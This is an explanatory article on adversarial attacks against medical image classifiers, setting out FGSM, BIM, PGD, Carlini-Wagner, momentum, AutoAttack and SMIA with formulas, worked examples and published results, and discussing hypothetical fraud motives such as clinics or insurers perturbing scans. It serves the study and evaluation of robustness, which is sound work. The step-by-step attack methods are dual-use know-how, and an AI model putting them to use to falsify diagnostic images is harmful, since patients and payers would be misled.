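# Iterative gradient attacks on medical image classifiers and the evasion of adversarial detectors

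## What is a gradient attack on a diagnostic image classifier?

A gradient attack on a diagnostic image classifier changes a medical image too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the neural network reading it give a wrong diagnosis. The attacker uses calculus to work out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that does. The altered image is called an adversarial example. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a barely visible perturbation could make an image classifier fail, and that the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on different images. In 2018 two research groups tried such attacks on networks for skin, eye, chest and brain images, and most of the medical work on attacks, detectors and defences follows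 from theirs.

### From pixels to a diagnosis

The network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, has three values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. These pass through a stack of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's output and applies a simple nonlinear function. The activations of the inner layers are called features. The penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, outputs a much shorter list, with 128 numbers in the classifiers that Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They built these classifiers in a way typical of the field. They took ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained on everyday photographs, replaced its top layers, and trained it further on medical images.

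The last layer converts the features into one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and the most probable class is the diagnosis. If "diseased" has a logit of 2.5 and "healthy" one of 0.5, the probability of disease comes out at 88%. The loss L measures how bad this answer is, given the true label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. Here that is 0.13 if the patient is ill and 2.13 if the patient is healthy.

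Training adjusts the classifier's weights θ, but not the images, to lower this loss over many images. It uses the gradient ∂L/∂θ, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels of a single image x to raise the loss, using the gradient ∂L/∂x, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. Backpropagation computes both gradients.

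*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of invisible changes to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, which lets tiny effects add up. As an invented example, suppose that taking one pixel value from black to full brightness would move the gap between the two logits by only 0.005. A change of one grey level then moves the gap by about 0.00002. But 150,528 such changes, each with its sign chosen to shrink the gap, add up to almost 3, enough to overturn the lead of 2 in the example above. With random signs, nearly all of the changes cancel and the total is typically below 0.01, which is why ordinary noise of the same size usually does nothing.

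Another explanation, compatible with the first, is that networks learn patterns that help to predict the diagnosis but that a tiny perturbation can switch from one class to another. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) perturbed training images until a first network took each one for a randomly chosen class, relabelled the images with those classes, and trained a new network only on them. To a specialist, such a training set looks like ordinary images with wrong labels. The new network still classified untouched images of colon tissue with 59% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class), where guessing would give 11%. So the patterns an attack manipulates carry real information about the label, at least within one data set. Networks that Mouton and colleagues trained to avoid these patterns lost 2 to 12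 points of accuracy on ordinary test images.

### Budgets, attackers and scores

An attack result means little without a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes as a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

The attacker's most important capability here is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. In an 8-bit image, one grey level is 1/255 of the full range, so with a budget of 1/255, a pixel at level 120 must stay between 119 and 121. The attacker may change every pixel by the full budget at once.

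An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. On a five-grade scale of eye disease, an untargeted attack on a grade-3 image can succeed with any of the other four grades, but a targeted attack needs one specific grade. With only two classes, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong answer.

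White-box and transfer attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and then uses it against the target model, where it may not work. For example, of 100 images that fool the substitute, 60 might fool the target. Many medical papers call transfer attacks black-box attacks.

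Two easily confused percentages describe the outcome of an attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines the success rate of an untargeted attack as the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the model to misclassify. If the model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and the attack flips 810 of those, the success rate is 810/900, or 90%. Robust accuracy is the share of all images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, here 90/1,000, or 9%.

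Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, and *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, treats any measured value as an upper bound. If a model keeps 60% accuracy under a weak attack and 5% under a better one, its true robust accuracy is at most 5%. Mouton and colleagues tested five small medical data sets at a budget of 4/255 with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The accuracy of ordinary networks fell to practically 0%, while networks trained with adversarial examples kept between 57% and 74%. Newer medical vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words, are also vulnerable. In *SafeMed-R1* (2025), their accuracy dropped to roughly 25% under a gradient attack, but stayed at about 84% if their fine-tuning had included such attacks.

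The last measure is AUC, the area under a curve that plots the rate of true alarms against the rate of false ones. A detector is a separate test that tries to flag adversarial examples, and its AUC is the probability that it scores a random adversarial example higher than a random clean image. For example, 10 adversarial images and 10 clean ones form 100 possible pairs, and a detector that ranks 98 of them correctly has an AUC of 98%. Random guessing gives 50%. Papers also report an AUC for the diagnostic classifier, which is calculated by comparing diseased images with healthy ones.

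### The recurring images

Most of the experiments draw on a few public collections, whose labels are less solid than the percentages suggest.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina. The usual source of retinal photographs is a set from the screening programme EyePACS, released for a contest on the data-science site Kaggle. According to *SSMD-UNet*, it holds 35,126 training and 53,576 test images, some out of focus or badly exposed. A clinician graded each image from 0 to 4. *Reproduction study using public data* (Voets, Møllersen and Bongo, 2019) points out that each image has only one grade, whereas ophthalmologists had re-graded every image for the 2016 study it tried to reproduce. Attack papers usually reduce the task to two classes and count grade 2 or worse as "referable", meaning the patient should see a specialist.

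The chest X-rays come from the US National Institutes of Health. In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) labelled the images automatically, using software that searched the radiologists' written reports for disease names and discarded negated or uncertain mentions. An extended version has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients and covers 14 diseases. *Weakly Supervised Deep Learning for Thoracic Disease Classification and Localization* (2018) reports that its labels are more than 90% accurate. Attack studies mostly focus on distinguishing pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, from "no finding".

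Accuracy is misleading here because most of the images are normal. The first release contained 84,312 normal images and 2,793 with pneumothorax, so a program that always answered "normal" would be right on 97% of them. Ma and colleagues report 94% accuracy for their chest X-ray classifier but an AUC of only 61%, which means it was poor at detecting the disease even before it was attacked.

The task is to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless moles (nevi) in magnified photographs of the skin. The images come from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. The archive includes HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images in seven classes that Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) assembled from clinics in Austria and Australia and described in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*. Pathologists confirmed the diagnosis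 under the microscope for more than half of the lesions, and the other labels come from follow-up, expert consensus or another imaging method.

MedMNIST is a family of miniature benchmarks. For *MedMNIST v2*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) shrank 12 collections of 2D images to 28 × 28 pixels. ChestMNIST comes from the chest X-rays above, which were originally 1,024 pixels a side, and DermaMNIST comes from HAM10000. PneumoniaMNIST has 5,856 X-rays of children, and RetinaMNIST has only 1,600 retinal photographs. Researchers can run many attacks on many models with little compute because the images are so small, but no clinician would diagnose from them. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), which ran attacks on seven of the sets, warns that they cannot replace validation on outside data or in the setting where a model will be used.

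### The first medical attacks

Both 2018 papers appeared as preprints that April, with rather different purposes. In *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) wanted a harder test for medical models. They objected that a test set of ordinary images cannot distinguish between two networks that score alike but handle extreme inputs differently.

They fine-tuned three networks to sort skin lesions into ten classes, using 1,300 images, and attacked them with three methods. One was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single full-size step along the sign of the gradient. All the attacks were transfer attacks. Averaged over the three methods, accuracy fell from 71% to 64% for InceptionV3, from 81% to 63% for InceptionV4 and from 80% to 56% for MobileNet, a compact network. MobileNet's accuracy varied widely with the method. It was between 21% and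 34% under FGSM and between 66% and 74% under the other two. Paschali and colleagues also attacked networks that outline brain structures in MRI scans, and these results showed their point most clearly. Two networks had the same overlap score of 0.86 on clean scans, but under attack one averaged 0.67 and the other 0.45.

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) wanted to make a security argument in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They trained a ResNet-50 for each of the three big tasks and attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps and keeps the total change within the budget. They used 20 steps and a budget of 0.02. The preprint does not state the pixel scale, so the budget is about five grey levels if values run from 0 to 1, or half that if they run from −1 to 1. For the transfer attacks, they trained a second network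 of the same architecture. They also tried adversarial patches, which are conspicuous inserts that work on any image.

| Accuracy | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, transfer | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Patch, transfer | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

Zero accuracy is worse than chance, since guessing on a two-class task would be right about half the time. These networks were wrong on every image, with an average confidence of 100%. As a control, Finlayson and colleagues pasted in pieces of real images that the model had classified most strongly as the desired class. Accuracy stayed between 67% and 92%, so covering part of the image does not explain the drop to zero.

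Paschali's numbers are milder than those in this table at least partly because the attacks differed. The attacks in the table took many steps with full knowledge of the model, while Paschali's numbers are averages over three methods that used borrowed perturbations. Later papers sometimes confuse the two sets of results. For example, Ma and colleagues credit Paschali with a fall from above 87% to almost 0%, but those figures fit Finlayson's experiment.

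### Who would want to fool a diagnostic network?

Finlayson's group devoted half of the preprint to motives for an attack. They developed the argument for a wider audience in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), published in *Science* with two Harvard law scholars among the coauthors. The argument starts with the money involved. American health care cost about $3.3 trillion in 2016, and the preprint cites an estimate of up to $272 billion lost to fraud in 2011. Doctors and hospitals earn more when an insurer accepts a more expensive diagnosis or procedure, insurers save money when they refuse, and both sides already shape records to their advantage. The *Science* paper describes "upcoding", billing for a more expensive service than the one performed, as rampant.

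An insurer might require a melanoma classifier to approve each mole removal. A dishonest clinic might first try submitting photographs of someone else's melanoma. The insurer could then check that the images belong to the right patient, which is feasible because skin, retinas and chests are nearly as individual as fingerprints. An adversarially perturbed image would pass that check because it does show the patient. Insurers could also have a reason to cheat. An insurer that must pay for eye surgery after a positive reading could perturb mildly positive retinal images so that the classifier reads them as negative. If regulators let an algorithm judge the outcome of a trial, a drug company could likewise perturb scans taken after treatment.

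The preprint gives further reasons why medicine might be an easy target. Specialists often disagree about borderline images, so a reviewer would struggle to prove that the classifier's answer was wrong. Clinics take images in standard positions and lighting, so an attack doesn't have to work under changing views, as it does on an altered road sign. Most medical classifiers also use one of a few public architectures, which should make it easier to transfer an attack from one model to another.

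All of these cases are hypothetical. Each requires a classifier whose output decides a payment or an approval, and a chance to alter the image before the classifier reads it. The experiments show that the networks are fragile, but not that anyone is in a position to exploit them. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in March 2019 that sophisticated attacks of this kind had "yet to be found in the health care context". They were also unsure about acting early, because rules written too soon could commit hospitals to a mistaken view of the threat, and withholding useful algorithms until they were robust might do more harm than good. Their most concrete proposal, which doesn't change the classifier, is to store a digital fingerprint of each image at capture so that an investigator can later check whether anyone has altered it.

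## How do iterative attacks find the perturbation?

FGSM, BIM, PGD and their successors are all attempts to solve the same optimisation problem. The attacker has an image x with the correct label y, and looks for an altered image x′ that

maximises L(x′, y) while keeping |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

For a linear classifier, a one-line formula gives the perturbation. Deep networks have no such formula, and trying every possibility is infeasible, since even a limit of one grey level allows three settings for each of 150,528 pixel values. But the attacker can compute the gradient at any single point with only one forward and one backward pass through the network. The gradient is a good guide only near that point, and the methods differ mostly in how they handle this limitation.

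### One full-size step

FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient once, at the original image, and moves every pixel by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry (+1 or −1) and discards its size. The size is not needed because the budget limits each pixel separately, so changing one pixel does not reduce how much the others can change. If the loss were exactly linear, the step would raise it by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, the largest increase possible within the budget.

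The FGSM step is optimal for logistic regression, a classifier that takes one weighted sum of the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% after a step of a quarter of the brightness range.

With deep networks the loss curves, and the step can go wrong. Take an invented classifier with only two pixels. Let a and b be the changes to their values, with a budget of 0.5 each, and let g be the margin, meaning the logit of the correct class minus the logit of its rival:

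g = 0.8 − a + 0.2b − 4ab.

The attack succeeds when the margin g is below 0. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^−g), so the loss rises exactly when the margin falls. At the clean image, (0, 0), the margin is 0.8. Its slope there is −1 in a and 0.2 in b, so FGSM raises a and lowers b, moving to (0.5, −0.5).

Based on the two slopes, the margin there should be 0.2. But the last term of the formula, which had no effect on the slopes at the start, adds 1.0, so the true margin is 1.2. The attack has strengthened the correct classification. A shorter step in the same direction would also fail, because the margin never drops below 0.71 along that line.

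### Many small steps

BIM takes a small step, recomputes the gradient where it has landed, and steps again. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, wrote it as

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size. The Clip function moves any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range, and also keeps it between 0 and 255. With steps of 0.1, BIM takes this path through the example:

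| Step | (a, b) | Margin g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.80 |
| 1 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.72 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0) | 0.60 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.40 |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.12 |
| 5 | (0.5, 0.3) | −0.24 |
| 6 | (0.5, 0.4) | −0.42 |

Like FGSM, the first step moves b in the wrong direction, but only slightly. At (0.1, −0.1), the slope for b has changed from 0.2 to −0.2, so the attack starts raising b. After the fifth step, the classifier misclassifies the input.

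The sixth step would take a to 0.6, which is over the budget, so clipping puts it back to 0.5 while b moves to 0.4. This is called projection, which means replacing a point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside it. When the budget applies to each pixel separately, projection clips each value, and the other pixels can keep changing after one reaches its limit.

Kurakin and colleagues compared the two methods on 50,000 everyday photographs from ImageNet. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budget, 2 grey levels, but did little more damage until the budget reached 32. BIM did more damage than FGSM at every budget below 48. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) likewise found BIM and PGD more effective than FGSM on cancer images.

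In a targeted attack, the update subtracts the gradient of the loss for the desired class instead of adding the gradient for the true class. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class the network considered least likely, because they found mistakes between similar classes, such as two breeds of sled dog, uninteresting.

Ma and colleagues omit the clipping from their BIM equation, as does *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025). As written, these equations can produce a perturbation larger than ε when the steps add up to more than ε. The documentation of a widely used software library, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), describes BIM as PGD without the random start, which agrees with the original equation.

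### Random starts

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack. It begins at a random point within the budget and then proceeds like BIM:

x₀ = x + u,  xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

where each entry of u is a random number between −ε and ε, and Π is the projection.

BIM follows the same path every time it starts from the same image, so rerunning it after a failure gives the same result. PGD can restart from a different random point. In the two-pixel example, the margin has a local minimum of 0.2 at (−0.5, −0.5), where every small move within the budget increases it. A run that starts at (−0.3, −0.3) goes straight to that point and stays there. If the steps are very small, 32% of random starts end there and the rest reach (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is −0.6.

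A single random start is therefore less likely to succeed here than BIM's start from the clean image, which does succeed. But the attacker needs only one success, and the chance that five random starts all fail is about 0.3%.

To check how much the starting point matters on real networks, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, taken from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The runs ended far apart but at nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better solutions than PGD.

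Small differences in loss can still decide whether an image flips, especially when a network has learned to resist attacks. Mądry and colleagues also attacked a digit classifier that they had trained on adversarial examples, and measured its accuracy with different numbers of steps and starts:

| Accuracy under PGD | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

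More starts and more steps both helped, and neither replaced the other. But the comparison didn't use equal computation, since 20 starts of 40 steps need 800 gradients and the single long run needs 100. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) likewise reports that restarts are most useful against models trained for robustness, where they let the attack explore more of the permitted range.

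### How far the steps can reach

A pixel can't move further than the step size times the number of steps. If that product is smaller than the budget, the attack can't use the whole budget, whatever the gradients are. In the example, four steps of 0.1 end at (0.4, 0.2) with a margin of 0.12, and the attack fails even though a perturbation within the budget would succeed.

Ma and colleagues accordingly give the usual range for the step size as ε/T ≤ α < ε, where T is the number of steps. With α = ε/T, a pixel reaches its limit only if every step goes in the same direction. In the example, b was at 0.3 after five steps, not 0.5, because the first step went in the wrong direction. Kurakin and colleagues took a few more steps than the minimum. They moved each pixel by one grey level at a time and took 10 steps for a budget of 8 levels, or 20 steps for a budget of 16.

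A random start requires the steps to cover more distance, since a pixel that begins at −ε has to travel 2ε to reach +ε. On the digits, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 and steps of 0.01. Forty steps cover 0.4, which is less than the full width of 0.6, while a hundred steps cover 1.0. That may be part of the reason the longer runs did better. On the photographs, their steps were larger relative to the budget, at 2 grey levels for a budget of 8, so even 7 steps covered 14 levels.

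Steps can also be too large. With steps of 0.5, BIM's first move in the example is the FGSM jump to (0.5, −0.5). Both slopes have changed sign there, so the second move leads back to (0, 0). The third repeats the first, and the attack alternates between these two points however many steps it runs. Readers can therefore judge little about an attack's strength from the number of steps unless the paper also gives the step size.

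### A loss on the gap between logits

The attacks described so far follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. This gradient becomes tiny when the network gives the true class a probability very close to 1. A sign step ignores the gradient's size, so a tiny gradient still works. But if the gradient is small enough, the computer rounds it to exactly zero, so its sign is also zero and the pixel doesn't move.

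A network's gradient can vanish without the network being any more robust. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a published defence whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel, which made PGD ineffective. They divided all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any classification because the largest logit stays the largest. This restored the gradients, and the robust accuracy measured with PGD was then much lower.

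Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already proposed a different loss in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They compared seven candidates by how small a perturbation each one led to. The best and the worst differed by a factor of about three, and cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, was among the worst. Their preferred loss works directly on the gap between logits. For an untargeted attack it is

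f(x) = max(z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j, −κ),

and the attacker tries to make it small. The first part is the margin from the worked example, with the strongest wrong class as the rival. The constant κ sets how far the attack goes on after it has succeeded. With κ = 0 it stops pushing as soon as the class flips, and with κ = 5 it continues until the wrong class leads by 5.

Carlini and Wagner's original attack for a per-pixel limit searched for the smallest limit that would work, rather than using a fixed budget. Minimising the largest pixel change directly worked badly, because only the most-changed pixel counted at each step and the search kept switching between two pixels. They instead penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold by 10% each time the attack met it, until it no longer could.

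The attack that medical papers call L∞ CW is simpler. It keeps the loss and hands it to PGD, as Mądry and colleagues did:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓf(xₜ))).

Ma and colleagues call their attack targeted, but their equation only lowers the true class's score, so any other class counts as success. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023) does describe an attack aimed at a chosen class, but its equation appears to have the two logits in the wrong order. As printed, the equation would push the image away from the target, the opposite of what the text describes.

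In a two-class diagnosis there is only one rival class, so the gap in the CW loss is the margin g, and cross-entropy rises exactly when g falls. From the same starting point, PGD takes the same steps with either loss until the wrong class leads by κ, unless the cross-entropy gradient has rounded to zero. A two-class defence that survives both PGD and this form of CW has therefore passed nearly the same test twice.

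With more classes, the two losses can lead to different perturbations, and neither is always stronger. The robust digit classifier kept 94.0% accuracy against 40 steps with the gap loss, slightly more than the 93.2% it kept against ordinary PGD. Croce and Hein tested both losses on 43 defended models. With the PGD settings that were most often best, robust accuracy averaged 54.8% under cross-entropy and 50.4% under the gap loss. These results fit Mądry's conjecture less well, because changing the loss let PGD find perturbations that it had missed with cross-entropy.

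### Momentum and automatic step sizes

The momentum iterative method (MIM) changes the direction of the step. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argued that plain iteration is too greedy: it follows whatever the latest gradient suggests and ends up in poor local maxima that are peculiar to one model. MIM instead keeps a running total m of the gradients:

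mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁,  xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁).

The decay factor μ controls how much weight earlier gradients get, and setting μ = 0 gives BIM. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute entries puts all the gradients on the same scale, so one large gradient can't dominate the total. Dong and colleagues set α = ε/T, which makes clipping to the budget unnecessary, but a pixel can then change by the full ε only if every step moves it in the same direction.

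In the two-pixel example with μ = 1, the first gradient contributes −0.17 to the total for b and the second contributes +0.25. The sum is just above zero, so b reverses direction at the same point as in BIM. If the second gradient had been a little weaker, b would have kept falling for another step. Momentum smooths out jitter in this way, but it can also delay a necessary change of direction.

Momentum does little for a white-box attack. On the four ordinary ImageNet networks that Dong and colleagues attacked, FGSM succeeded between 55% and 73% of the time, while the iterative attack succeeded at least 98.5% of the time with or without momentum. Momentum helps in transfer attacks, where it roughly doubled the success rate in many cases.

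None of this tells the attacker which step size to use. Auto-PGD, from Croce and Hein, chooses it during the attack. Each iteration makes an ordinary PGD step to a trial point and then mixes in some of the previous movement:

zₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),
xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + 0.75 · (zₜ₊₁ − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)).

The step size α starts at 2ε, enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. The algorithm can halve it at fixed checkpoints, which in a run of 100 iterations come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. This spacing gives the attack time to explore at first and lets it refine more often later. The algorithm halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since then and the step size didn't change at that checkpoint. After each halving, the search restarts from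 the best point found so far.

This fixes the endless cycle in the example. Suppose the search is jumping between (0, 0) and (0.5, −0.5) in steps of 0.5. The best point so far is (0, 0), so the search goes back there and halves the step to 0.25. Ignoring momentum, it then moves through (0.25, −0.25) and (0.25, 0) to (0.5, 0.25), where the margin is −0.15.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six hand-tuned versions of PGD on the same 43 models. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but average robust accuracy fell only from 54.8% to 54.0%, much less than the four points gained by changing the loss. The main benefit of the automatic step size is that users choose only the number of iterations, so they can't weaken the attack, accidentally or deliberately, by choosing a bad step size.

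### The four parts of AutoAttack

The gap loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle disturb its gradients too. Croce and Hein therefore divide the gap by another gap. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

DLR = −(z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged. AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD on two losses with two attacks of different kinds:

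- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, untargeted.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted version of DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), also aimed at nine classes, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class instead of the highest loss within a budget.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes, keeps those that help, and may query the model 5,000 times per image.

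The first three run for 100 iterations at a time, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses the same four, and attributes their popularity to their fixed settings, automatic checks and variety of methods. Square Attack is included partly to test defences whose gradients are useless, since it doesn't need gradients.

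AutoAttack's design assumes about ten classes, but many diagnostic tasks have two. The DLR loss uses the third-largest logit, so it is undefined for a two-class model. The targeted version also uses the fourth-largest, so it needs at least four classes. Anyone testing a pneumothorax detector has to drop or replace the attacks that use DLR, and the result is no longer the standard AutoAttack.

### An attack designed for medical images

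All of these methods come from work on everyday pictures. Qi, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Stabilized Medical Image Attacks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, argued that they are unreliable in medicine because a retinal photograph, a CT slice and an endoscopy frame have so little in common. Their attack, SMIA, is an iterative sign attack with a second term in the loss:

L_SMIA = L(f(x + η), y) − α · L(f(x + η), f(x + Wη)).

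Here f is the network's output, η is the current perturbation, and Wη is that perturbation after a Gaussian blur. α is a weight, not a step size, and was 1 in the main experiments. The first term, which Qi and colleagues call loss deviation, is the usual one and pushes the prediction away from the true label. The second, loss stabilisation, penalises a perturbation whose effect changes when it is blurred. The idea is that a perturbation that works only in its exact form sits on a narrow peak of the loss, and that the penalty steers the search towards broader, flatter regions. The first iteration uses only the deviation term because there is no perturbation to blur yet.

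They tested SMIA on three tasks: grading diabetic retinopathy in 3,662 retinal photographs from the APTOS 2019 contest and 11,000 from the Kaggle set, finding artefacts such as bubbles and blur in 2,500 endoscopy images, and outlining the lungs in 20 CT scans of COVID-19 patients. Each attack ran for 10 iterations. On the APTOS photographs, accuracy fell from 81% to 67% under PGD and to 57% under SMIA. On the CT scans, it fell from 88% to 69% under PGD and to 61% under SMIA. In the endoscopy test, an older attack designed for object detectors lowered one of the two measures more than SMIA did.

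The paper's "FGSM" baseline seems to be an iterated attack, closer to BIM. Its results are identical to those for SMIA without the stabilisation term on every task where both appear, and they improve with more iterations, which can't happen with a one-step method. If so, the baseline is a fairer test of the stabilisation term, but the paper has no true FGSM baseline.

For the retinal images, Qi and colleagues set ε to 0.00005, 400 times smaller than the 0.02 with which Finlayson and colleagues had reduced a retinal classifier's accuracy to zero using ordinary PGD. PGD's weak results may therefore reflect the tiny budget more than anything peculiar to medical images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is the size of each step, ten steps add up to about an eighth of a grey level, which would be lost to rounding when the image was saved in 8 bits. Carlini and Wagner had warned about this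 in 2016, and counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after they had rounded every pixel to a whole grey level.

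## How small a change is enough, and why?

A change of one grey level per pixel is usually enough to fool an undefended diagnostic network, and sometimes a third of a grey level is enough. The usual reference is the set of attacks by Ma and colleagues, published as a preprint in 2019 and in *Pattern Recognition* in 2021. They also concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs, but this conclusion has weaker support because it rests on a comparison between very different attacks.

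### Accuracy at one grey level

Ma and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on each of three two-class tasks: referable diabetic retinopathy, pneumothorax and melanoma. All the attacks were white-box and untargeted. BIM took 40 steps of ε/40, while PGD and CW took 20 steps of ε/10. They varied the budget from 0.2/255 to 5/255 and looked for the smallest one at which nearly all attacks (more than 99%, for example) succeeded. At 1/255 the accuracies were:

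| Accuracy at 1/255 | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| FGSM | 1.2% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| BIM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| CW | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

BIM's 40 steps add up to exactly the perturbation budget, so a pixel reaches the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction. The attack still worked almost every time, which suggests that it didn't need the whole budget. FGSM did nearly as well on retinal images and X-rays but failed on 30% of the skin images, probably because the loss is more curved around them.

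The skin test set has 533 images, but its percentages match whole numbers of images only if the total is 467, the number the classifier got right before the attack. The figures under attack therefore seem to be 100% minus the attack's success rate on those 467 images. The 30% would be a robust accuracy of about 26% over all 533 images. The size of the budget is also in some doubt, because Ma and colleagues scaled the pixel values to run from −1 to 1. If they set ε on that scale, 1/255 is only half a grey level.

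They then made the X-ray task harder by adding a third class, masses, and a fourth, nodules. This time they also reported results at 0.3/255:

| Accuracy at 0.3/255 | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.0% | 90.0% | 84.3% |
| FGSM | 16.3% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| BIM | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| PGD | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| CW | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

Accuracy under attack falls as the number of classes grows, except for CW with three classes. Each extra class gives an untargeted attack another wrong label that counts as success. Some of these labels are easy to reach because the classes are similar, as a nodule is essentially a small mass. The trend is clearest for FGSM because the iterative attacks already removed almost all accuracy in the two-class task. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) also reports a larger drop in accuracy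 for multi-class models than for two-class models in its benchmark.

Saving the image in 8 bits would erase a change of 0.3 grey levels, so results at such small budgets only measure how sensitive the network is.

### Are medical networks easier to fool than others?

Ma and colleagues compare their result of less than 1/255 with a figure of more than 8/255 for everyday photographs, such as those in ImageNet. The second figure comes from a graph by Kurakin and colleagues and is a poor match for the experiment by Ma and colleagues.

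The higher figure is for a targeted attack, which pushed each photograph towards the least likely of 1,000 classes, whereas the medical attacks only had to push each image over the nearest boundary. Kurakin and colleagues also used far fewer steps, only two or three at their smallest budget. That budget was 2/255, so their graph doesn't show what happens to a photograph at one grey level. They wrote that the least-likely-class attack ruined the classification of most images even at relatively small budgets, which doesn't suggest that photographs resist it much.

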